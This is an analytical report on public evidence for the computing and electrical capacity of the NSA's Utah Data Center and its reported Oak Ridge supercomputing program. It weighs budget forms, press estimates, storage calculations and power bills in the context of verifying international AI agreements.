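# Public evidence on the computing capacity of the NSA's facilities in Utah and Oak Ridge

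## The two sites and the measures used to judge them

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American intelligence agency that intercepts and deciphers foreign communications. It belongs to the Department of War and, according to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, "leads the U.S. Government in cryptology", which for the agency covers both spying on foreign signals and securing the government's own systems. The agency needs large-scale computing to store and search what it intercepts and to break the codes that protect some of it. NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* mentions both the growing volume of modern signals and the codes, but does not describe the machines that deal with them. Public discussion of those machines has centered on two sites, one in Utah and one in Tennessee, and the government has not published the computing power of either.

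The Utah Data Center stands at Camp Williams, a military training ground near Bluffdale, south of Salt Lake City. The government completed it in 2014. KCUR's *Booting Up*, a 2013 report by Howard Berkes of National Public Radio, describes four computer rooms, called data halls, totaling 100,000 square feet. Generators, chilling plants, water tanks, substations and offices take up more than a million square feet, and the site requires 65 megawatts of power. The NSA planned to keep only about 100 technicians there, with analysts logging in from elsewhere. James Bamford, who has written three books about the agency, told Berkes that the site would serve as the NSA's "external hard drive". It also backs up the agency's other data centers. Officials said this precaution stemmed from a 2006 power outage that shut down the NSA for three days.

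Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), in Tennessee, belongs to the Department of Energy and does most of its computing openly. Its best-known machine, Frontier, is a supercomputer for civilian science. Journalists have reported since 2012 that the laboratory also houses a classified NSA supercomputing program in Building 5300. If those reports are right, the NSA mainly stores data in Utah and does fast calculation in Tennessee, though it could put either kind of machine at either site.

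### Why outsiders want to know

For the first few years, people were interested in these sites mostly because of surveillance, and wanted to know how many emails and phone records the NSA could keep. The sites now also draw interest because of AI. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips, and a government that already runs secret computers has somewhere to put such chips without telling anyone.

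The computing capacity of these sites matters to people drafting international limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, require approval for mid-sized ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than a handful of AI chips together outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects. An American intelligence agency's data center is an obvious place for China to ask about.

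*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for the AI data centers they know of and making sure that nobody has hidden others. The NSA's sites fit this scheme awkwardly because their contents are secret even though the buildings are not hidden. By Berkes's count, 145,000 people a day drive past the Utah site on the interstate.

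Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden capacity is already the hardest part of verification. They judge that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. However, a satellite image of a known government data center does not show whether it contains AI chips. Sales records might help more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for, so an agency whose building and power supply are visible would need to conceal only its chip purchases.

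An estimate that is too high could also do damage. If a rival government believes the NSA has a large training program, it has a reason to start its own, whether or not the NSA's exists.

### Measuring electricity

Much of the public evidence concerns electricity, and the units are easy to confuse. A megawatt (MW), one million watts, measures the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the electricity a site uses by drawing one megawatt for an hour. A steady draw of 20 MW comes to 480 MWh in a day and about 175,000 MWh in a year. Engineers size substations in megawatts, while utilities bill mainly by the megawatt-hour. Dividing a year's megawatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load but does not show any peaks.

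Only part of this electricity, called the IT load, reaches the computers. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's electricity divided by its IT load. If a site draws 30 MW and has a PUE of 1.5, its computers use 20 MW and the other 10 MW goes to everything else.

Outsiders rarely know the PUE of a secret site, so they have to use an industry figure. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 1.52 in 2026 and 1.65 in 2014, the year the Utah site was finished. New sites often reach 1.3 or lower where the climate suits cooling by fresh air or evaporating water. Larger sites also tend to have lower PUEs, and *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) gives an average of 1.36 when they are weighted more heavily.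 The imaginary 30 MW site would have an IT load of about 18 MW at a PUE of 1.65 and about 23 MW at 1.3. This uncertainty is real but tolerable compared with some of the others in this subject.

The industry surveys report an average PUE over the year, while Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs AI data centers, also uses a peak PUE, which is the most power the whole site can take divided by the most its computers can take. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless there is better evidence. Peak PUE is the right figure for converting a site's maximum supply into IT load, while a year's electricity bill depends on the average. Donnellan and colleagues caution that PUE works better for following one site over time than for comparing a few sites.

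Floor area is a much weaker guide than electricity. In one survey of data center operators, the most common density was still 4 to 5 kilowatts per rack (the cabinet that holds the servers), but about one in seven operators had at least some racks above 50 kilowatts. Two data halls of equal size could therefore differ tenfold in the power their computers use. Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief information officer, similarly warned Berkes that the size of the Utah halls was no basis for calculating how much data they could hold.

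### Measuring computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. AI researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and would require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upward. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures the speed of a machine. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training runs outright above limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and two of those four would also ban machines faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A limit on speed applies to a machine whatever its owner does with it, so an inspector could in principle enforce it without learning what the machine calculates, which is important for an intelligence agency.

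AI accelerators are the chips that do this arithmetic for AI. Most are GPUs, which engineers first developed for graphics. Researchers commonly use Nvidia's H100 as a yardstick and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI puts the H100's speed at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility, would take almost exactly a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran at that speed without a pause. Chips run well below their top speed during training, so the actual time would be longer.

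Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000. An H100 and its share of the server around it therefore need about 1 to 1.3 kW.

A petaflop machine performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. An exaflop machine performs a thousand times as many, or a quintillion per second (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). In the November TOP500 ranking covered by that article, the Chinese machine LineShine is first with 2.198 exaflops, and Oak Ridge's Frontier is third.

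These speeds are not directly comparable with the figures for AI chips. TOP500's announcement of its June list (2026) describes LineShine's result as double-precision performance, which means the machine stores each number in 64 bits, as much scientific work requires. AI training can use much less precise numbers, often of 8 bits, which a chip can process much faster. About 500 H100s have a combined theoretical speed of one exaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, but they would be far slower than Frontier on the double-precision test. A report that the NSA has an exaflop machine would therefore be of little use without the precision at which the speed was measured.

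### Capacity, use and kind of machine

Each site raises three separate questions: how large an electrical load it can carry, how much of that capacity it uses, and what kind of machine uses it. Press accounts tend to confuse these questions, usually by treating the power supply as a measure of computing capacity.

The first two measures can differ widely, as they did at the Utah site in 2013. The site was built for 65 MW, but Vanee' Vines, an NSA spokeswoman, told Berkes that it was ready for the installation of machines to begin, which implies that it had the power capacity but no computers yet.

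Knowing how much power a site uses would still not show what machines it runs. TOP500 (2026) lists the speeds of the fastest computers and the power draw of most of them. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws 29.7 MW, and Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, draws 29.9 MW, yet El Capitan is four times as fast, at 1,809 petaflops against 442. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, draws more than one and a half times as much power as Frontier and is slower. These are all supercomputers, but the same 30 MW could also run more than 20,000 H100s, or a warehouse of disk drives that does very little arithmetic.

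### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Metered records, such as electricity and water bills, deserve the most trust because both the utility and its customer have little financial reason to accept a false reading. But a meter usually covers a whole site, including the chillers as well as the computers.

Official planning documents (permits, building specifications, environmental reviews and budget requests) come next. Epoch AI rates permits among the most reliable sources on what a developer intends to build, but plans can change. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of a data center in Wisconsin. Planners also tend to provide for the largest load they might need, so their figures are better evidence of capacity than of use.

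Statements by named officials rank third. Officials who speak on the record can be held to what they say, but they also choose what to leave out. Anderson told Berkes that "we built it big because we could", but the NSA would not disclose how many servers or how much data the site would hold.

Unnamed sources are weaker still, because a reader cannot judge what they had access to, how long ago they saw it, or why they are talking. Their accounts are worth keeping, though, because there may be no others for a classified machine.

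Estimates by outsiders rank last because they can differ widely, as they do for Utah. William Binney, a former NSA official turned whistleblower, put the site's storage at 5 zettabytes, while others went as high as one yottabyte, 200 times as much. Careful methods reduce the error considerably. Epoch AI calculates IT load from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and estimates that its results fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Even so, its analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at the Wisconsin site for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. The quality of an estimate also depends on its inputs, so simple arithmetic on a metered bill can be more reliable than an official's passing remark.

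This ranking is by reliability, and the most reliable evidence addresses the questions that matter less for AI. Utility bills show how much a site uses, and planning documents show how large a load it can carry. Neither usually identifies the computer installed there, and to identify it outsiders have had to rely much more on unnamed sources and inference.

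## What construction records show about the Utah Data Center

Like the rest of the military, the NSA has to ask Congress for money to build. For each project, the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) sends Congress a form that describes the building and itemizes its cost. The forms for the Utah Data Center are unclassified. Their only statement about the mission is that "agency activities are classified", but they describe the floors, wiring, pipes and fences in detail.

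### From the first appropriation to completion

Design work began in November 2008. Congress provided the first $181 million in mid-2009 through a war spending bill, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* (2009). The money was for primary construction, power access and security, including $6.8 million for perimeter fencing. At that point the NSA planned two phases costing about $800 million each. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that the first phase would supply 30 MW and include the infrastructure for the 65 MW the site would need after the second phase.

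By February 2010 the two phases had become a single project. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2011 Budget Estimates* (2010) put its cost at $1,529.5 million. Congress authorizes the total for such a project once, then appropriates the money year by year. The NSA requested $398.4 million for 2011, $246.4 million for 2012 and $191.4 million for 2013, which leaves about $693 million for the earlier years. DatacenterDynamics reported that Congress had approved more than that, $800 million, for the first phase alone, but this figure was probably the NSA's request or a ceiling on spending.

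The Army Corps of Engineers managed the construction. It narrowed the bidders to five teams in April 2010 and chose a joint venture of Balfour Beatty, DPR and Big-D on September 24, according to the contractor McAlvain's project page, *Utah Data Center*. The NSA and the Corps broke ground on January 6, 2011. The NSA's announcement, *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011), called the site the largest Department of Defense project in the country and presented it as a cybersecurity facility.

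In 2009 the NSA aimed to complete the data center in March 2013. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Budget Estimates* (2011) gave a completion date of May 2014, and the department's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Budget Estimates* (2012) brought this forward to December 2013. Electrical faults then delayed the opening, and the government finished the project in May 2014.

### What each cost figure covers

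Press accounts give the cost as anything from $1.2 billion to $2 billion. Most of the difference comes from what they count.

The $1.2 billion figure is the value of the Corps' main construction contract, according to Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010). The NSA used the same figure at the groundbreaking as though it were the price of the whole data center, which probably helped it spread.

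The $1.5 billion is the amount Congress authorized for the project: $1,330.1 million for construction, $66.5 million for contingencies, $79.6 million for supervision, inspection and overhead, and $53.2 million for design. Contingencies and supervision account for $146 million of the roughly $330 million difference between this total and the main contract. Some of the rest probably paid for earlier work, since the Department of Defense dates the first construction contract to August 2009, a year before the Corps chose the joint venture. The NSA also announced a separate contract with a Utah state body, the Military Installation Development Authority, to bring utilities to the site. It is unclear whether that contract was funded from the $1.5 billion or from another budget.

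The $1.7 billion figure in ENR's *$1.7 Billion Data Center Project*, a trade report on the five finalists, matches the rounded "grand total" of $1,737.9 million on the budget forms. That total combines the authorized project with $208.4 million of "inventory" as of September 30, 2008. Inventory on these forms normally means property that already exists, but nobody had begun to design the data center by that date. The $208.4 million cannot be completed parts of the project, so $1.5 billion is the better figure for what the government set out to build.

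No single line on the forms comes to $2 billion. The Department of Defense also lists $192 million for equipment and utilities and $66.8 million for planning and design, both from other budgets. Adding these to the grand total gives $1,997 million, or $1,788 million without the unexplained inventory. The match with $2 billion could be a coincidence. Deseret News' *Big Brother is coming* (2009) had already put $1.9 billion in its headline two months before the itemized request appeared.

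None of these totals gives a separate price for the computers, so they cannot show how much computing power the NSA bought. They do show that power and cooling cost far more than the building shells. Electrical work cost $648.8 million, nearly half of the construction total and about $10 million for every megawatt of computers. Cooling and other mechanical systems cost $215.2 million. The shells cost $56.4 million, or about 4 percent of the total.

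The same 2012 budget request includes a second NSA computing center, the High Performance Computing Center at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. It was to have 60 MW for its computers, almost as much as Utah, but its electrical work would cost only $225 million. The Utah specification requires a dedicated substation for each uninterruptible power system (the batteries and switches that keep computers running when the grid fails). The list of electrical requirements for Fort Meade does not include these substations. One possible reason is that analysts need stored data at all hours, while a long calculation can restart after an outage. That would fit the reports that Utah is mainly for storage, but it is weak evidence, because both sets of figures are early estimates and Fort Meade may already have had electrical equipment that the new center could use.

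The design would also have suited supercomputers. The forms for both sites call for space that can support "state-of-the-art high-performance computing devices". The Utah halls have chilled water for both air-cooled and water-cooled machines, with pipes sized to remove the heat of the full electrical load. Water cooling is useful for AI because the densest AI racks need liquid cooling. The planners first specified a floor capacity of 1,500 pounds per square foot and later reduced it to 1,200, which is still twice the Fort Meade figure.

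### The layout

Published sizes for the site range from 1 million to 1.5 million square feet. Nextgov gives the Corps' breakdown: 100,000 square feet of raised floor for servers and storage, 900,000 for technical support and offices, and 500,000 for facilities such as the electrical substation, fuel storage and visitor control center. The 1 million figure leaves out the 500,000 square feet of facilities.

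Each of the four data halls has a quarter of the raised floor, or 25,000 square feet. Dice's *Blueprints Show Limits to NSA Mega Datacenter* (2013) mistakenly gives each hall 100,000 square feet, an error that would quadruple any estimate based on floor area. Dice was summarizing an article in *Forbes*, whose reporter Kashmir Hill had obtained blueprints of the site. The blueprints show the halls in four separate buildings, with administration, batteries, generators and security facilities around them. The security facilities include a dog kennel, which the budget forms also list, a small sign that the blueprints were genuine.

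### How much data the halls could hold

Estimates of the site's storage are given in petabytes (a thousand terabytes each), exabytes, zettabytes or yottabytes, each unit a thousand times the one before. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that NSA officials would say only that they had considered Moore's law, the tendency of computer hardware to improve exponentially, when planning the capacity.

The *Forbes* article estimated the center's storage capacity at 3 to 12 exabytes. KSL's *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show* recounts that Hill showed the blueprints to Brewster Kahle, the engineer behind the Internet Archive, who estimated 12 exabytes. Paul Vixie, another internet engineer, expected the site to hold less than 3 exabytes when it opened.

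Lux Ex Umbra's *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a post on a blog about signals intelligence, sets out the calculation most clearly:

1. An efficient hall needs 25 to 30 square feet for each rack, including the aisles. A hall of 25,000 square feet therefore holds about 830 to 1,000 racks, and the four together hold about 3,300 to 4,000.
2. The densest storage racks on sale in 2012 held 2.5 petabytes. With the 4-terabyte disks of the time, that means 625 disks in each.
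3. Multiplying the two gives 8.3 to 10 exabytes, on more than two million disks.

Lux Ex Umbra then checked the result against the center's expected power use. Kahle estimated that large storage systems needed about 4.2 MW per exabyte, so the 30 MW that the NSA expected to use in the halls at first would power about 7 exabytes of storage. The blog's final estimate was 7 to 10 exabytes.

The two experts in *Forbes* must have made different assumptions about the racks. With 4,000 racks, Kahle's 12 exabytes would require 3 petabytes per rack, more than the best product of 2012 could hold. But if each rack took up 10 square feet, the halls would hold 10,000 racks, and each would need to store 1.2 petabytes. Vixie's figure of under 3 exabytes implies less than 0.75 petabytes per rack across 4,000 racks. Lux Ex Umbra rejects his figure because using 30 MW for so little storage would be implausibly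 wasteful in a new building. That objection holds only if nearly all the power goes to storage. Vixie could be right if the NSA used much of it for processors that search the data.

The total could be higher if the NSA used tape, which takes up about a quarter of the floor space of disks for the same data and uses very little power when nobody is reading it. Lux Ex Umbra gives a possible total of 15 to 20 exabytes if the NSA used a lot of tape, but argues that an agency planning mostly for tape would probably not have bought so much power and cooling.

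William Binney's 5 zettabytes is more than 400 times Kahle's estimate. Michigan Public (2013) describes it as a calculation but gives no working. With 4,000 racks, the NSA would have had to fit 1.25 exabytes into each, 500 times what the best rack could hold. In a legal declaration of September 2012, Binney gave a much lower figure, putting the likely capacity "in the range of multiples of ten" exabytes, which is close to the blueprint estimates. Lux Ex Umbra suggests that his larger numbers referred to future growth. Disk capacity for a given cost had been growing tenfold every 4.2 years, and at that rate a site with 10 exabytes in 2013 would reach 5 zettabytes in about 11 years. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two numbers, but it depends on the growth continuing. Disks ten times larger than those of 2013 would bring the halls to only about 100 exabytes.

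Press accounts, especially those involving James Bamford, linked the yottabyte to the site. Ashbrook (2012) introduced *NSA Spy Hub*, a March 2012 broadcast with Bamford, by telling listeners that the center would move "yottabytes" of data. The figure seems to have come from an internal Defense Department report from about 2008 on storage for data from drone video and other sensors. The Salt Lake Tribune traced the phrase "exceeding exabytes and possibly yottabytes" to that report, which estimated what the whole military's networks might one day need, not how much the NSA could store in one building. The report is probably the 2008 study by the research contractor MITRE that Deseret News cited in its article on the Utah site.

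Manufacturers also could not have supplied a yottabyte of storage. *Storing All That Stuff* (DSHR's Blog, 2013) points out that the world's factories were producing less than 600 exabytes a year, so filling a yottabyte would have taken their entire output for about 1,700 years.

To test each estimate, the table shows how much data each rack would have to hold if there were 4,000 racks, and how much power the disks would need at Kahle's rate.

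| Estimate | Total storage | Storage per rack | Power for the disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vixie | under 3 exabytes | under 0.75 petabytes | under 13 MW |
| Lux Ex Umbra | 7 to 10 exabytes | 1.75 to 2.5 petabytes | 29 to 42 MW |
| Kahle | 12 exabytes | 3 petabytes | 50 MW |
| Binney (2013) | 5 zettabytes | 1,250 petabytes | 21,000 MW |
| Yottabyte accounts | 1 yottabyte | 250,000 petabytes | 4.2 million MW |

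Only the first three fit a building designed for 65 MW. They would also have been useful to the NSA. Lux Ex Umbra reports that, by the agency's figures, the NSA was processing about 29 petabytes of internet data a day, or 10.6 exabytes a year. It reportedly deleted most of this after three days. A site with 10 exabytes of storage could have kept nearly a year of this data.

### Whether floor space or power is the tighter limit

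The same rack count gives the power available per rack, which affects how well the halls would suit AI. The budget forms specify the 65 MW as "technical load", or IT load. Divided among 3,300 to 4,000 racks, that is 16 to 20 kilowatts each. This was high for 2014, when the NSA expected to start with 30 MW, or about 8 kilowatts per rack.

A current AI rack draws more than 100 kilowatts. At 100 kilowatts each, 65 MW would run 650 racks. With 25 to 30 square feet per rack, they would take up 16,000 to 20,000 square feet and fit in one of the NSA's four halls. Even with 100 square feet per rack, including cooling units and network equipment, they would cover only about two-thirds of the four halls' combined floor space.

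Power is therefore a far tighter limit for AI than floor space. Filling the floor with AI racks would take 330 to 400 MW, five or six times the design load. The limit may be a little lower than 650 racks, because the forms require the load to be distributed across the halls. If each hall has a quarter of the power, it could run about 160 AI racks and would be mostly empty. Putting all the racks in one hall would mean rewiring it.

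If the NSA wanted more AI computing in Utah than 65 MW allows, it would need more substations, transformers and cooling equipment, but not another data hall, so outsiders should look for these additions rather than new halls.

### Building work since 2014

There is no clear public evidence that the NSA has expanded the site, but the record has gaps. The Department of Defense described the 2013 money as the "final increment" and listed no further projects at Camp Williams for the next three years. Its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2014 Budget Estimates* (2013) contain no NSA project in Utah. The agency's two named construction projects that year, worth $489 million together, were both at Fort Meade, and most of the money was for the High Performance Computing Center. The project list in NSA's *Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2015), for fiscal year 2016, also covers only Fort Meade. The agency was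 still building at Fort Meade a decade later, and its *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Data* (2025) includes a third increment for a building on the East Campus.

Two years without a Utah project do not rule out work in other years. Small jobs could also go unnoticed, because the yearly requests include money for minor construction and planning that is not assigned to any site. A large expansion would be harder to hide. According to Lux Ex Umbra, photographs from 2013 show 36 cooling-tower cells, 18 at each end of the complex. Anyone with a recent satellite image could check whether the NSA has added more.

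The NSA could replace disks in the halls with AI accelerators drawing up to the original 65 MW without requesting construction money or visibly changing the site. It pays for equipment from other budgets, and the building already has water cooling and a strong floor.

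## How much electricity the Utah site can draw

Nearly every account of the Utah Data Center gives its power as 65 MW. Writers have taken this to mean the most its computers can use, the most the whole site can use, or the amount the site uses constantly. The official planning documents support the first meaning.

### Where the 65 megawatts come from

The 65 MW figure goes back at least to the Department of Defense's *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, dated May 13, 2009. The department asked for money to build a data center with a "technical load" of 30 MW, and 65 MW was the allowance for later growth.

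The number reached the press within two months. In *Spies like us*, a Salt Lake Tribune story, LaPlante (2009) wrote that the center would need at least 65 MW, about as much as all the homes in Salt Lake City. Colonel Scott Olson of the Utah National Guard told LaPlante that Camp Williams would need a separate substation to supply it. Two large power corridors already crossed the camp, and Olson called them a chief reason for the NSA's interest. On the same day, *NSA Plans $1.6 Billion Utah Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reported two phases of 35 MW each, or 70 MW in all. Miller probably used the size of the second phase for both by mistake, since going from 30 MW to 65 MW takes another 35 MW.

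In a notice to bidders dated February 3, 2010, the Army Corps of Engineers described the Utah project as a "Tier III, 65 MW technical data center". Tier III is an industry grade for sites where the operator can take any one piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers.

The estimate of computing power depends on what "technical load" means. In the data center industry it means IT load, but military engineers have sometimes used it more broadly to include the air conditioning the equipment needs to run. The industry meaning is more likely here because the Department of Defense and the Corps also used the industry's reliability tiers. The broader meaning is possible, though, and would lower the estimate by perhaps a quarter.

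By 2013, press reports no longer distinguished between the 65 MW design figure for the computers and the constant consumption of the entire site. Michigan Public's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013) presented the 65 MW as the NSA's own indication of the site's computing power. In September of that year, Howard Berkes wrote in a report carried by the radio station WFDD that "running the complex requires 65 megawatts". A month later, Gorman (2013) wrote in *Meltdowns Hobble NSA Data Center*, a front-page story for The Wall Street Journal, that the site "continuously uses" that much. None of these reports mentioned a meter reading.

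If the 65 MW is for the computers alone, the whole site would need about 91 MW at Epoch AI's assumed peak PUE of 1.4. If the 65 MW covers the whole site, the computers could use about 46 MW at the same PUE.

The site can draw at most 65 MW, and the NSA probably meant to stay below that. Lonny Anderson, the agency's chief information officer, told Berkes that having four data halls let him keep copies of the same data in more than one hall and use a hall for testing. He also mentioned "some flex room in a data hall". An operator that keeps spare room for tests and new equipment will not normally run every hall at its limit.

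### What the reported bills imply

The best-known figure for the site's electricity bill, $40 million a year, is a forecast. The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) traced it to an estimate published in *Wired* magazine in 2012, before the site opened.

If the whole site uses a steady 65 MW, it consumes 569,400 MWh a year, and the forecast bill of $40 million implies a price of about $70 per MWh. Industrial customers in Utah were paying roughly $60 on average at the time, according to the federal Energy Information Administration, so the forecast is plausible but slightly high. If the computers alone used 65 MW, and the PUE averaged 1.3 over the year, the site would consume about 740,000 MWh at an implied price of $54 per MWh. That is slightly below the industrial average, as one might expect for a very large customer with its own substation. Since one implied price is above the average and the other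 is below it, we can't tell from the bill whether the 65 MW covers the whole site or only the computers.

The $40 million annual bill forecast in 2012 may not be independent evidence of the site's load. The simplest way to forecast it would have been to multiply 65 MW by the hours in a year and an assumed price. Dividing the bill by a price to estimate the load may just reverse that calculation.

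Reporters have published other dollar figures that conflict with it. The table shows the site's average total load that each would imply at $60 per MWh.

| Reported figure | Source | Implied average load |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million a year for electricity | *Wired*, cited by The Salt Lake Tribune | 76 MW |
| More than $1 million a month for electricity | Gorman | more than 23 MW |
| $20 million a year for maintenance | Michigan Public | 38 MW at most, if electricity is included |
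| $6 million a year from a 6 percent electricity tax | KSL | 190 MW |

Gorman attributes the monthly figure to project officials and documents, which makes it the most interesting of the four. It does not match the 65 MW in the same sentence, because a steady 65 MW for $1 million a month would cost about $21 per MWh, a third of the usual price. "More than $1 million" could mean $3 million, which would fit 65 MW at the usual price. But if the bill was close to $1 million, the site was using about 20 MW in the autumn of 2013, when most of its computers could not yet have been running. Testing and cooling equipment might account for some of that use.

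The maintenance figure came from Harvey Davis, the NSA's director of installations and logistics. It probably excludes electricity, since a $40 million power bill alone would exceed it. If it does include electricity, the site's average load was expected to be well under 65 MW.

The $6 million figure comes from KSL's *Spy center could be exempt from utility tax under new bill*, which also gives the $40 million electricity bill. Six percent of $40 million is $2.4 million, as the Tribune calculated. A six percent tax would raise $6 million only if the NSA bought $100 million of electricity a year, which is far too much for this site. Someone probably mistook six percent for $6 million.

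### The electrical failures of 2012 and 2013

Gorman's story was mainly about failures in the site's electrical system. There were ten between August 9, 2012 and September 25, 2013, according to project documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. They were arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between two conductors and gives off enough heat to melt metal.

Each failure did up to $100,000 of damage, so the ten together cost at most $1 million, a small fraction of the $648.8 million budgeted for electrical work. The delay was more serious. GCN (2013), a trade publication that summarized the story, reported that the center was supposed to open in October 2013. According to the documents Gorman cites, the first data hall was planned to open in October 2012, so the project was already a year late.

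The government and its contractors disagreed about the cause of the failures. The contractors brought in more than 30 independent experts, who ran 160 tests over 50,000 hours of work. On September 23, 2013, the contractors announced that they had found the "root cause" and proposed to fix it with a device they had already begun to install. The tenth failure came two days later. Investigators from the Army Corps of Engineers concluded that the causes of eight of the ten failures were still unproven, and that the proposed changes might not prevent more. Current and former officials said the devices would limit the damage from faults but not prevent them. The investigators also found that normal quality controls in design and construction had been bypassed in the rush to finish.

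The Corps promised that the center would be "completely reliable" before the NSA took it over, and the government finished the project the following May. The contractors must therefore have satisfied the Corps, but Gorman's story was published too early to cover how, and it does not show whether the repairs reduced the load the system could carry.

The failures are not evidence that the NSA was running an enormous load. Vanee' Vines, the NSA spokeswoman, said they had occurred "during testing", and Gorman reported that they had prevented the agency from using its computers. The severity of an arc fault depends mostly on how much current the supply can push into a short circuit and how quickly the breakers cut it off, so a fault can be severe with hardly any equipment switched on.

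The same story contains better evidence that the load was small. One official said the NSA planned to turn on some of its computers that week, and another said the cooling systems were still untested. Nobody could safely have run 65 MW of computers with untested cooling, so "continuously uses 65 megawatts" cannot have been a measurement of what the site was drawing in October 2013.

### Records that could show actual use

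The Utah legislature came close to creating a public record of the data center's electricity use by accident. In April 2013 Governor Gary Herbert signed HB325, which let the state's Military Installation Development Authority collect a tax of up to 6 percent on the electricity that Rocky Mountain Power, the local utility, sold to the data center. If the authority had collected the tax at the full rate, anyone who learned the revenue could have divided it by 0.06 to get the electricity bill, then used the price of electricity to estimate the average load. For example, revenue of $1.2 million would have meant a bill of $20 million and a load of about 38 MW.

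The NSA objected within weeks. In emails that The Salt Lake Tribune obtained through a records request, Davis told the governor's staff that stable electricity rates had been "a major factor" in the choice of Utah. Dice Insights' *Utah Set to Exempt NSA Datacenter From Power Tax, After All* (2013) reported that the director of the authority then said an earlier administration had promised the NSA no increase for six years, and that he had not known about the promise. A second article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) noted that the NSA had still not released details of how much energy the site would use.

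The legislature considered an exemption the next year. The version debated that February, in the Utah Legislature's *Military Installation Development Authority Amendments* (2014), would have barred the tax on any federal data center begun before 2012 unless a manager of the center agreed in writing. The House passed a revised version 72 to 0, and the governor signed it on March 29, according to LegiScan's *Military Installation Development Authority Amendments* (2014). If the final law kept that condition, the authority could collect the tax only with the NSA's consent.

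The Military Installation Development Authority's accounts would be a poor guide even then. Its 2024–25 budget, in *Resolution 2025-06* (2025), still has a spending line for the Utah Data Center but combines taxes from all the authority's projects in a single revenue figure.

Rocky Mountain Power knows how much electricity the site uses because it reads the meter, but utilities do not normally publish figures for individual customers. Regulators may have more information. A 2026 Utah Legislature overview of data center approvals lists the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, among the bodies that may have to review a project's electricity supply. New reporting rules might not make the site's use public. According to a summary by Better Utah, a 2026 bill would require large data centers to report their energy use every year, but utilities would pass on only combined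 totals. Federal energy statistics are also too broad, because their annual totals cover whole departments and a single data center accounts for a tiny part of the military's use.

The Utah Legislature's *Utah's Data Centers, 2026* (2026) gives the state's one published figure for the area, about 50 MW of data center capacity in Bluffdale. That is less than the NSA site's design load of 65 MW, and Bluffdale also has commercial data centers, so the legislature's staff probably left the NSA out.

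Letters between the builders and the utilities might show how much electrical capacity the NSA requested. Green (2016), in *US Army Corps of Engineers NSA Data Center (Utah electric/gas utilities)*, asked the Corps for all such correspondence under the Freedom of Information Act. The state authority's files might also contain the figure, because its first job under its 2010 contract with the NSA was to plan the site's power, water, sewer and drainage connections. Both sets of papers would cover the site's design and contain little about how much electricity it has used since. The city's water bills are the best substitute found so far for records of that use.

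#### Generator permits

Air-quality permits for the backup generators could help settle what the 65 MW means. The Corps required generators that could carry the site's entire load, and the 2009 budget request included pollution controls for them. According to the Utah Legislature's overview, backup generators at data centers can require a state air permit.

These permits can be very specific. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Class I Air Quality Operating Permit to Construct* for an Amazon site near Reno lists 342 main emergency generators of 3,490 kilowatts each, totaling almost 1,200 MW. With generators of that size, the Utah site would need at least 19 if its total demand were 65 MW, or at least 27 if its computers alone drew 65 MW and its total demand were 91 MW. The actual number would be higher because operators install spares, and an analyst would have to guess how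 many. Neither Gorman nor the Tribune's reporters cite a generator permit for the Utah site. Such a permit would improve the estimate of the site's capacity, but it would not show the normal load because backup generators are idle most of the time.

### Why the substation sets a limit

Power companies send electricity over long distances at high voltage, and a substation's transformers reduce the voltage to a level that a site can distribute. Each transformer has a rating for the power it can carry without overheating, as do the cables and circuit breakers. All the electricity the NSA buys from the grid passes through this equipment, so the substation limits how many computers the agency can run, even if the halls have room for more.

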